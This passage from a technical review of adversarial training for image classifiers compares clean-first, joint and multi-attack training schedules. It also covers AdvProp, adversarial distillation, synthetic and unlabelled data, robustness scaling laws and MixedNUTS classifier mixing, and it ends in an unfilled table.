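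The starting network made a bigger difference than TWINS did. With ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on CUB, a randomly initialised ResNet-50 reached 12.4% clean accuracy and 3.7% accuracy under 10-step PGD. Those figures rose to 53.3% and 19.7% with ordinary pretraining, and to 65.7% and 26.6% with robust pretraining. Liu and colleagues concluded that robust pretraining is "indispensable" for robustness on the new task.

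Ngnawé and colleagues dispute this, since their schedule makes ordinary pretrained networks both usable and partly robust. But starting from a robust network was still a large advantage in their results. On Aircraft at 4/255, an ordinary Swin with the schedule reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy, while a robust Swin with a fixed ε reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy. Applying the schedule to the robust Swin raised clean accuracy to 77.2% but lowered robust accuracy to 49.9%. A developer who can find a suitable robust network therefore has less need for a schedule, and may lose robustness by using one.

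## Experiments that compare joint and sequential training

Adversarial Evolution Training, the nested two-stage procedure of Wang and colleagues, keeps the total number of epochs fixed and replaces the first adversarial epochs with clean ones. In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, one network trained on clean images for 20 epochs and then on attacked images for 80, while the baseline trained on attacked images for all 100. Both used 20-step PGD at 8/255 during training. The clean stage raised clean accuracy from 70.16% to 72.97%, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 36.2%. On a ResNet-50, the clean stage also shortened the run by 17%, because a clean epoch took 19 seconds and an adversarial one took 124.

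Most of the robustness appeared soon after the switch, within about five epochs for convolutional networks and ten for a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues think that the clean stage has already sorted the images into rough clusters, so the adversarial stage only has to adjust existing features. They support this with a bound on the loss under attack, which in outline is:

```
loss under attack  ≤  average training loss
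                      +  (L / T) · sum of the shifts between successive training distributions
                      +  a term that shrinks as the training set grows
```

T is the number of training rounds, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the input. The paper argues that features from clean training make the shifts in the second term smaller, but it assumes this effect without proving it. The sudden switch from clean to attacked images is also a shift, which adversarial-only training doesn't have.

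The length of the clean stage matters, as this table shows for runs that all lasted 100 epochs. The paper doesn't name the attack, but the robust accuracies are close to those it reports elsewhere for 20-step PGD.

| Clean epochs out of 100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 40.13% |
| 10 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
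| 50 | 64.02% | 36.8% |
| 60 | 62.1% | 35.06% |

A clean stage of up to 30 epochs helped a little or did no harm, while one of 50 epochs lowered both accuracies by more than 3 points. The learning rate schedule probably explains why more clean training lowered even clean accuracy. The learning rate fell smoothly to zero over the 100 epochs, and was at 90% of its starting value after 20 epochs but 35% after 60. A longer clean stage therefore left the adversarial stage with fewer epochs and smaller steps. Restarting the learning rate at the switch might change the result.

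### How strong the baselines were

The adversarial-only baseline reached 70.16% clean accuracy and 36.23% under AutoAttack. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on attacked CIFAR-10 images and got 82.50% and 48.04%, about 12 points higher on both measures. ReBAT, a stronger training method, reaches 82.09% and 50.72% with a similar network. The clean stage added 2.8 points, much less than a better baseline would have added.

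The choice of network probably explains part of this shortfall. Wang and colleagues took their convolutional networks from a standard software library, whose ResNets are built for larger photographs. The first layers of these ResNets shrink a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8, which loses much of the detail. ResNets adapted to CIFAR-10 keep the full resolution for longer.

The baseline also changes from one table of the paper to the next. All of these runs are on CIFAR-10 and compare 20 clean and 80 adversarial epochs with 100 adversarial epochs:

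| Comparison in the paper | Clean accuracy, adversarial-only | Clean accuracy with clean stage | Gain | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 70.16% | 72.97% | +2.81 | −0.02 |
| Across datasets | 69.63% | 71.33% | +1.70 | +0.45 |
| Against curriculum training | 71.03% | 72.41% | +1.38 | +0.87 |
| Sweep of stage lengths | 67.5% | 68.41% | +0.91 | – |

The baseline's clean accuracy varies by 3.5 points, more than any of the gains. Some of this variation may come from different networks, since the tables don't list the network used. The paper also reports no repeated runs. Still, clean accuracy rose in all four rows. It also rose on CIFAR-100, from 44.07% to 45.85%, although accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 16.63% to 16.23%. A small benefit to clean accuracy therefore looks plausible, but its size is uncertain.

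The gain, if real, might come from less overfitting rather than from the clean stage. Long adversarial training tends to overfit, and the main results use the final checkpoints. The two-stage network had 20 fewer adversarial epochs. Adversarial-only training for 80 epochs would have been a useful baseline, and would have taken even less time than two-stage training.

### A clean start for TRADES

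Wang and colleagues also trained for 20 epochs on clean examples before 80 epochs of TRADES, which is their closest comparison of sequential training with a joint loss. Compared with 100 epochs of TRADES, this raised clean accuracy from 72.07% to 77.85%, accuracy under 20-step PGD from 23.65% to 28.45%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.61% to 21.91%.

These are the largest gains in the paper, but they are measured against its weakest baseline. In the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, even the setting with the least weight on robustness reached 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% under 20-step PGD, beating this version of TRADES on both measures. Li and colleagues report 82.78% clean accuracy and 47.63% under AutoAttack for TRADES on a ResNet-18. Starting with clean training may improve a badly configured run without helping a well-configured one. With MART, whose baseline was not as weak,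 the clean stage added only 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 1.5 points under AutoAttack.

In the same table, the clean-first sequence has almost 1 point more clean accuracy than TRADES from scratch, and 17 points more accuracy under AutoAttack. Both used the same number of epochs, so this is a direct comparison of sequential and joint training. But TRADES scored so far below its published results that the comparison provides almost no evidence about the order of training.

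### Long-tailed data

The idea for Adversarial Evolution Training came from earlier work on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many images and most have very few. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, noticed that the leading method for such data, AT-BSL, reached its best robust accuracy around epoch 25 and then declined while its clean accuracy kept rising. Their own method starts with ordinary training on clean images and then switches to attacked images with a new loss. That loss has three parts:

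1. The average of the classes' losses, so that a class with 50 images counts as much as one with 5,000.
2. A penalty on classes whose loss is far from this average.
3. The sum of the squares of each class's share of the total loss, which rises when a few classes account for most of it.

TAET identifies weak classes by their loss rather than their number of images, because a class with plenty of images can still be hard to recognise. It had better accuracy and robustness than AT-BSL when every class counted equally. But the two methods differ in both the loss and the order of training, so we can't tell how much the clean stage contributed. The best clean stage lasted 40 epochs, longer than on balanced data, possibly because the network needs more time to learn anything about rare classes that an attack could damage.

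### AdvProp and separate batch normalisation

An older experiment, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), compared joint training with the reverse order. The researchers, from Google and Johns Hopkins University, wanted to use adversarial examples to make ImageNet classifiers more accurate on ordinary images, not to make them robust to attacks. They trained networks for 175 epochs on images attacked with five-step PGD at a budget of 4/255, then on clean images for the rest of the run.

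This sequence recovered almost all the accuracy that adversarial-only training had lost, and in a large network it was more accurate than ordinary training. But Xie and colleagues suspected that the clean stage was overwriting some of what the network had learned from attacked images, so they developed AdvProp. It trains on both kinds of image in every update and gives each kind its own batch normalisation layers, as Xie and Yuille did in their robustness experiments.

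Suppose a unit's activations have a mean of 2 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. In a batch with equal numbers of each, a shared layer subtracts the mean of the mixture and divides by its standard deviation:

```
mean of the mixture                 =  (2 + 4) / 2      =  3
standard deviation of the mixture   =  √(1² + 1²)       =  1.41

typical clean image, shared layer:     (2 − 3) / 1.41   =  −0.71
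typical clean image, separate layer:   (2 − 2) / 1      =   0
```

With a shared layer, a typical clean image looks unusually low to the next layer, and a typical attacked image looks unusually high. When only clean images arrive at test time, the stored mean of 3 doesn't fit them. Separate layers avoid this. One AdvProp update works as follows:

1. PGD attacks a batch of clean images, using the network with its auxiliary normalisation layers.
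2. The clean batch passes through the network with the main layers, and the attacked batch passes through the same network with the auxiliary ones.
3. The training code adds up the two losses and updates the shared weights.

After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers. The table compares clean accuracy on ImageNet for a medium-sized and a large EfficientNet, with the same attack used in every case.

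| Training | EfficientNet-B3 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Attacked images only | 78.2% | – |
| Attacked images, then clean ones | 81.5% | 84.8% |
| Joint, shared normalisation | about 81.3% | 85.1% |
| Joint, separate normalisation | 81.8% | 85.2% |

AdvProp beat sequential training on both networks, by 0.3 and 0.4 points. Sequential training did slightly better than joint training with shared layers on the medium-sized network and slightly worse on the large one. All these differences are small, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs.

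The computing budgets weren't equal either. With a five-step attack, an epoch on attacked images takes about six times as much computation as a clean epoch, and a joint epoch about seven times as much. Sequential training used clean epochs in its second stage, so if both methods ran for the same number of epochs, AdvProp used considerably more computation.

Separate normalisation mattered more in four ResNets. Joint training with shared normalisation layers lowered their clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points compared with ordinary training, while AdvProp, which uses separate ones, raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Whether sequential training outperforms joint training could therefore depend on how the joint method handles normalisation.

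AdvProp also helped with images that are hard to classify for reasons other than an attack. On EfficientNet-B7, it raised accuracy on a set of difficult natural photographs from 37.7% to 44.7%, and lowered the error score on images with blur, noise or similar corruption from 59.4 to 52.9. Joint training with shared layers reached 40.4% and 56.0 on the same two tests, so the separate layers accounted for more than half of the first gain and almost half of the second.

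Xie and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack. The attacks they used in training were fairly weak, and small networks did best with even weaker ones. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.6% clean accuracy with an attack budget of 1/255, but only 77.1% with 4/255. The experiment is good evidence that joint training can improve clean accuracy, but it doesn't show which order of training gives the best combination of clean and robust accuracy.

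### Distillation experiments from 2026

Two recent papers include ablations that compare "joint" training with "separated" or "sequential" training, and their results seem to contradict each other. Both papers study adversarial distillation, in which a small student network learns from the output probabilities of a large, robust teacher network.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, let the student improve the teacher in return. After ordinary distillation, training continues in two stages:

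1. The student stays fixed while the teacher trains for 20 epochs. On clean images, the teacher learns to match the student's output on a version of the image that PGD has changed to make it easier for the student. On attacked images, it learns to match the student's output on the clean original.
2. The improved teacher stays fixed while the student trains for another 30 epochs.

In the joint version, both networks trained at the same time for 30 epochs. The table shows the student's results on CIFAR-100, with WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher and the much smaller MobileNet-V2 as the student.

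| Training after distillation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.95% | 25.55% |
| Student only, with the original teacher | 57.09% | 26.15% |
| Teacher and student together | 56.93% | 26.30% |
| Teacher first, then student | 58.24% | 26.40% |

Training in separate stages gave 1.31 points more clean accuracy than joint training and almost the same robustness. Joint training did hardly better than continuing with the original teacher, probably because the student spent much of the run learning from a teacher that hadn't improved yet. The two versions also used different learning rates, and the joint version trained the teacher for ten more epochs. The paper reports a single result for each version.

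The other paper, which supplied the ResNet-18 baselines above, proposes CGARD. For each training image, CGARD looks for two altered versions within the budget. One should fool the student. On the other, the teacher must be at least as confident in the correct class as on the clean image. The sequential version finds the teacher's image first, fixes the teacher's output on it and then attacks the student. The joint version moves both images at every step of the search. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as the student, the results were:

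| Search | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 84.25% | 51.01% | 67.63 |
| Joint | 82.96% | 52.46% | 67.71 |

Joint search gained 1.45 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.29 points of clean accuracy, so it mostly traded one for the other. The two versions also used different measures of the gap between the networks' outputs, so again the order was not the only thing that changed.

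The results are compatible because the two ablations test different kinds of ordering. The CARD ablation concerns the order of training two networks, and the CGARD ablation concerns the order of two searches within a single update. Neither separates a clean objective from a robust one, so neither shows whether a developer should train for accuracy and robustness together or in turn.

The same caution applies to *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025). It replaces a network's convolutional layers with layers that describe their input as a combination of a few learned patterns. An extra parameter in each layer controls how much weight large errors in this description receive. Training the full version of these layers from the start worked worse than training a simpler version for 150 epochs and then the full version for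 another 50. Both stages used attacked images, so the comparison concerns the order in which parts of the network are trained. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to instability early in training, when the learning rate is high and the new parameters change along with all the other weights. Training on clean images first may help for a similar reason, since it also postpones the harder problem until the network is more stable.

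### Sequences that forget

Sequential training can fail badly when each stage covers a different attack. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network that was already robust to ℓ∞ attacks. They trained it on one type of attack after another, for three epochs each, and measured how each stage changed its accuracy under all of them. The types included attacks in other norms and image changes such as fog, blur and JPEG compression.

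Summed over the whole grid of results, the stages lowered robust accuracy by a net 35.5 percentage points. Training against one attack, which alters blocks of pixels, reduced robustness even to that attack. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

The paper explains the failure by how far the weights move. If a new stage changes them by a distance d, the average loss over the old and new attacks changes by at most roughly:

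```
change in average loss  ≲  −g · d · cos ψ  +  ½ · λ · d²
```

Here g is the length of the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the new attack, and λ measures how sharply the average loss curves. With g = 0.5, cos ψ = 0.6 and λ = 10, a move of 0.03 gives a bound of −0.0045, so the average loss falls. A move of 0.1 gives +0.02, and the loss may rise. The limit in this example is d = 0.06:

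```
safe distance  =  2 · g · cos ψ / λ  =  2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 10  =  0.06
```

A stage that trains for too long on one attack can pass this limit even if its first steps helped with both attacks. This happens sooner when the two gradients are less aligned. The formula is only a local approximation. The same reasoning applies to a clean stage that follows a robust one.

Switching between attacks more often reduces the problem. In the main experiment, networks trained for 10 epochs on 21 attacks. One method cycled through the attacks in a fixed order, while two joint methods computed the gradients for all 21 attacks in every update. One joint method averaged the gradients, and the other, PCGrad, first removed the conflicting parts, as in gradient surgery. The robust accuracies are weighted averages over the attacks, and all figures are means of five runs.

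| Method | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | SVHN: clean / robust | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 82.92% / 51.23% | 92.82% / 53.03% | 2,375 s |
| Joint, averaged gradients | 84.56% / 51.46% | 93.02% / 56.33% | 47,241 s |
| Joint, PCGrad | 84.44% / 52.07% | 93.22% / 57.58% | 47,824 s |
| CAS | 85.26% / 51.79% | 93.86% / 57.76% | 2,408 s |

Averaging the gradients was clearly better than the fixed cycle for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and for robust accuracy on SVHN. The differences in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and clean accuracy on SVHN were within the variation between runs. All the methods trained for the same number of epochs, but the joint methods took 20 times as long, so the comparison doesn't control for computation.

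Results for CAS, the paper's own method, suggest that much of the benefit doesn't require a joint update. CAS trains on one attack at a time and picks the next by a score. An attack scores higher if recent training on it lowered the loss on that attack or on others, and a bonus ensures that no attack goes unused for long. On CIFAR-10, CAS had clearly higher clean accuracy than averaging gradients and similar robustness, and it took about a twentieth of the time.

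A developer may have to train in sequence when a new kind of attack appears after the network is in use, because retraining from scratch on all known attacks would be slow. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, using 100 epochs of initial training and 10 epochs of fine-tuning for each new attack. Plain fine-tuning on the new attack reduced robustness to the earlier ones.

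Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss in both stages:

```
loss  =  loss on attacked images  +  λ · max over permitted x′ of ‖ h(x′) − h(x) ‖₂
```

Here h(x) is the list of the network's raw class scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an attack changes the scores for "cat" and "dog" from (4, 1) to (2, 3), the distance is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but measures the distance between scores instead of the divergence between probabilities. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the two distances, plus a term for the limited sample. So if neither attack changes the scores much, the network can't be much worse against one than against the other.

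Union accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack seen so far. The penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 points for a sequence of ℓ2 attacks, small spatial distortions and colour changes. Replacing the attack inside the penalty with random noise took less compute and worked during initial training, but it didn't preserve robustness to earlier attacks during fine-tuning.

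This remedy makes sequential training more like joint training. The fine-tuning stage still trains the network against the new attack, but the extra term also keeps the network's output on attacked images close to its output on clean ones.

### What the experiments compared

The table lists the main comparisons. The last column gives the clean and robust accuracy of sequential training minus that of the alternative, in percentage points.

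| Experiment | Order of the sequence | Alternative | Computation for the sequence | Robustness test | Clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Evolution Training, CIFAR-10 | 20 clean epochs, 80 attacked | 100 attacked epochs | 17% less | AutoAttack | +2.81 / −0.02 |
| The same before TRADES | 20 clean epochs, 80 of TRADES | 100 epochs of TRADES | less | AutoAttack | +5.78 / +2.30 |
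| AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 | 175 attacked epochs, then clean | joint, separate normalisation | probably much less | none | −0.4 / – |
| CARD, CIFAR-100 | teacher, then student | both together | 10 fewer teacher epochs | AutoAttack | +1.31 / +0.10 |
| CGARD, CIFAR-10 | teacher's image, then student's | both together | not stated | AutoAttack | +1.29 / −1.45 |
| Fixed cycle, CIFAR-10 | 21 attacks in turn | average of all 21 | 95% less | average over attacks | −1.64 / −0.23 |

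Only the two rows with TRADES and AdvProp compare sequential clean and adversarial training with training on a joint loss. The TRADES comparison has a very weak baseline, and the AdvProp comparison does not test the models under attack.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test would start by matching computation instead of epochs. With a ten-step attack, an epoch on attacked images takes about 11 times as much computation as a clean one, and a joint epoch takes about 12 times as much. If the joint method trains for 100 epochs, the total is 1,200 clean epochs' worth of computation, and the other methods get:

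```
adversarial-only:    1,200 / 11                                      =  109 attacked epochs
clean-first:         20 clean epochs, then (1,200 − 20) / 11         =  107 attacked epochs
shuffled control:    the same 20 clean and 107 attacked epochs, with the batches in random order
```

If clean-first training beats the shuffled control, the order matters. If the two perform equally well, the gain comes from the clean images, and a developer could mix them in at any time. A robust-first sequence with the same batches would test the reverse order.

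Each method also needs the same amount of tuning. This involves trying several weights and both kinds of normalisation for the joint method, and trying several stage lengths and restarting the learning rate at the switch for the sequences. Settings should be chosen using held-out images, not the test set. A simple check on the tuning is to compare the baselines with published results, which for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are about 82% clean accuracy and 48% under AutoAttack.

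Training several networks with each method and comparing their clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy, for example 50% under AutoAttack, would be more informative than comparing one network from each. Changing the weight or stage length moves a network along the trade-off, and CGARD's two searches show how easily such a move can be mistaken for an advantage. Raising the attack budget until accuracy reaches zero would also help to rule out gradient masking.

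With more runs, the test can detect smaller differences. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, two methods have to differ by about 0.7 points with three runs each, or 0.4 points with five, to pass the usual 95% test. Confirming a difference as small as CARD's 0.10 points under AutoAttack would take about 70 runs of each method.

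## More data, larger models and combined classifiers

Most of the differences between training orders were under 3 points. Adding training images has raised both clean and robust accuracy by much more, and it works with both joint and adversarial-only training. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robustness needs far more examples than clean accuracy does. Labelling is usually the obstacle, because someone has to look at every image.

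### Unlabelled images with machine-made labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, avoided most of that work with a procedure called robust self-training:

1. An ordinary network trains on the labelled images, with no attacks.
2. This network assigns a label to each image in a much larger unlabelled set.
3. A new network trains on both sets with the TRADES loss.

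The second network inherits the labels but not the weights, so this is joint training on more data rather than sequential training.

For CIFAR-10, the unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in that collection don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to pick 50,000 likely matches for each class, and removed any that were close to a test image. For SVHN, they used the dataset's extra images without their labels. The robust accuracies are against PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN.

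| Dataset | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 labelled | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | the same and 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| SVHN | 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN | the same and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN | 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

On SVHN, using the true labels instead of machine-made ones added only 0.4 points. AutoAttack didn't exist yet, and it would probably lower all the robust accuracy figures somewhat. But the gain from extra images doesn't depend on the attack. With a different training method that allows a mathematical guarantee, the extra CIFAR-10 images raised guaranteed accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

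The same experiment gives a rare look at how the accuracy gap changes with more data. Ordinary training on all 550,000 images reached 96.4%, only 0.4 points more than on the original 50,000, while robust training gained 4.8 points:

```
gap with 50,000 images:      84.9 − 96.0  =  −11.1
gap with 550,000 images:     89.7 − 96.4  =   −6.7
```

The first robust figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' published network, which has a slightly different architecture, so the change in the gap is approximate. The change still suggests that a good part of the loss on CIFAR-10 came from having too few images.

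The method still works fairly well when data is scarce or partly irrelevant. A network trained on only 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones was more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone. Using a fifth of the unlabelled images gave about half the gain. Robustness also improved noticeably when half of the unlabelled images were random pictures. However, in the theoretical model that Carmon and colleagues analysed, if only half the images are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total.

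### Images from diffusion models

A developer without a suitable collection of images can generate one with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image in a series of small steps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a model called EDM that generates images of a requested class, so each image comes with its label. For the CIFAR datasets, EDM was trained on only the ordinary training images.

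To get one million images, they generated five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% in each class. For larger sets, they kept every generated image. Each training batch mixed original and generated images in a fixed proportion. An epoch on CIFAR-10 was still 50,000 images, so it took no longer than before. With 30% originals, 15,000 of those images were original and 35,000 were generated.

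The table compares the best results for each network, given as clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The middle column is for images from DDPM, an older diffusion model. The first three rows use WideResNet-70-16, and the others use WideResNet-28-10.

| Dataset and budget | No generated images | DDPM images | EDM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 85.29% / 57.14% | 88.74% / 66.11% | 93.25% / 70.69% |
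| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 90.90% / 74.50% | 92.41% / 80.42% | 95.54% / 84.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 60.86% / 30.03% | 63.56% / 34.64% | 75.22% / 42.67% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 92.87% / 56.83% | 94.39% / 61.09% | 95.56% / 64.01% |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 51.56% / 21.56% | 60.95% / 26.66% | 65.19% / 31.30% |

Part of this gain comes from longer training, since the CIFAR runs with EDM images lasted 2,000 epochs and those without generated images lasted 200. But the longer training is itself partly a benefit of the generated images, because a network that keeps training on new images doesn't overfit. The effect of a better generator is easier to isolate. With WideResNet-28-10, one million images and 800 epochs in both cases, replacing DDPM with EDM raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.33% to 91.43% and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 63.96%. Repeated runs of a similar set-up varied by about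 0.15 points.

Both generators in the TinyImageNet row were trained on the full ImageNet dataset, which contains TinyImageNet and much more. When Wang and colleagues trained EDM on TinyImageNet alone, the generated images added only about 2 points to each accuracy. A generator can't supply much that its own training images lacked, at least on a harder task.

Earlier attempts on full ImageNet also brought limited improvements, according to Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They found that the training loss can start to oscillate, which leads to overfitting, and proposed ways to dampen the oscillation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. Training a classifier to align its own features with those of the diffusion model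 improved adversarial training on every dataset tested.

### Scaling laws and a limit near 90%

If more images and larger networks keep helping, one can ask where the gains would end. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. The main one is:

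```
loss  =  A / N^a  +  B / D^b  +  E
```

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. Lower-quality images increase both B and E.

The cost of training follows from the same two numbers. For these networks it was about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs). The factor is large because every update includes ten attack steps and because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the image. For the WideResNet-70-16 that held the CIFAR-10 record until then:

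```
7,822  ×  267 million parameters  ×  100 million images  =  2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs
```

According to the fitted formulas, that network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% under AutoAttack. It was almost as accurate as the larger network and 0.9 points more robust, and once trained it needed less than a third of the computation per image. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that a developer can use a network half the best size for a given amount of training computation if they increase that computation by only 10%. Since training computation is proportional to N × D, the smaller network would have to see 2.2 times as many images.

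Their largest run, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, took more than 10²¹ FLOPs and set the record of 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. But even with unlimited, perfect training images, the fitted curve flattens out at about 90% robust accuracy, and getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024. At the same idealised speed, the record run would take a single GPU about four weeks.

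The exact limit is uncertain because the curve extends almost a billion times beyond the largest run. Two versions of the formula put the final loss with perfect images at 0.48 and 0.52. The law is also based only on WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, so a better architecture or training method could change the limit. Later work hasn't contradicted the prediction of slow progress. The ViT-L/2 of 2025 trained for 10,000 epochs and gained 1.3 points of robust accuracy over the WideResNet-94-16.

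### Images that people get wrong too

To find out why the curve should stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions, and on average they got about 64% right. If people also classify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy would be:

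```
(7,371  +  about 1,675) / 10,000  =  90.46%
```

The same people did about 25% better on the unattacked versions, so the attack had evidently changed what they saw. With GPT-4 as a fourth rater, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of these, most people and the network chose the same wrong class. One image labelled "horse" had visibly become something else.

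Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Attacks at 8/255 seem to change the class of a CIFAR-10 image often enough to set a real limit on measured robustness, whereas Yang and colleagues' distance measurements suggested that such changes are rare. Those measurements can miss a change of class because an attacked image can look like a cat to people while remaining far from every cat picture in the dataset.

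The close match between 90.46% and the fitted limit is limited evidence. Three raters from one research team are a small sample, the attack targeted the network rather than the raters, and their accuracy on the remaining 7,371 images was assumed rather than measured. The finding that 727 images were invalid is more reliable, because anyone can inspect those images.

### Robust training on web images

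On ImageNet, the largest gains have come from scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. Its clean accuracy is about 5 points higher than that of the leader on RobustBench, which doesn't list this model, and its robust accuracy is about 11 points higher. It also reached 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under attacks limited by ℓ1, a norm that adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixel values.

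To limit computation, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on small images. The network processed 12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336. An 84 × 84 image has about a seventh of the pixels of a 224 × 224 one, so the first stage took far less computation than the number of images suggests. Both stages used attacked images, so the training moved from less to more computation per image rather than from clean to adversarial training. The 12 billion images still amount to more than 9,000 passes through ImageNet, which is more computation than most developers can manage.

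A similar approach works for models that connect images with text. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions, and it can recognise classes it was never trained on. Earlier defences took a finished CLIP model and added a short adversarial fine-tuning stage. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained on attacked web images from the start. They report about 20% higher robustness on ImageNet than the best earlier models, along with better recognition of clean images. They also used vastly more robust training, which may explain some or all of the advantage over clean-first sequential training.

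Training on more web images helps much less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes tests of ordinary networks on ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and similar corruption. A CLIP model trained on the 400 million images of LAION-400M failed on 38.4% of them. A nearly identical model trained on LAION-2B, which is five times as large, failed on 37.5%. Larger networks did considerably better, and so did networks of the same size trained on more carefully chosen images.

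### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

A developer who already has an accurate network and a robust one can combine their outputs without any further training. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the class probabilities:

```
mixed  =  (1 − α) · accurate  +  α · robust          with α between 0.5 and 1
```

The accurate network contributes only its top choice, counted as 100%, because its actual confidence could be higher in a wrong answer under attack than in a right one on a clean image. The combined classifier therefore always picks the robust network's choice if that choice leads the runner-up by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 when α = 0.8. The table shows the calculation for three pictures of a cat, using invented probabilities.

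| Picture | Robust network: cat / dog / frog | Accurate network | Mixed: cat / dog / frog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.15 | cat | 0.52 / 0.36 / 0.12 | right |
| Attacked | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | dog | 0.56 / 0.36 / 0.08 | right |
| Attacked, small lead | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | dog | 0.40 / 0.52 / 0.08 | wrong |

In the first row, the robust network is wrong but has low confidence, so the accurate network's correct prediction determines the combined output. In the second, the attack makes the accurate network wrong, but the robust network's confidence in the correct class is high enough to outweigh the error. In the third, mixing causes an error, since the robust network alone would have been right.

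Mixing works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS strengthens this tendency. It standardises the robust network's class scores, pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power, which widens clear leads far more than narrow ones. With a power of 4, scores of 3 and 1 become 81 and 1, while scores of 1.1 and 1 become only 1.46 and 1. Tuning these steps requires an attack on 1,000 images, which takes one to three hours on a single GPU. A search over a few hundred settings then finds the best values in seconds.

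| Dataset | Robust network: clean / AutoAttack | Accurate network: clean | MixedNUTS: clean / AutoAttack | Billion operations per image, robust alone and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
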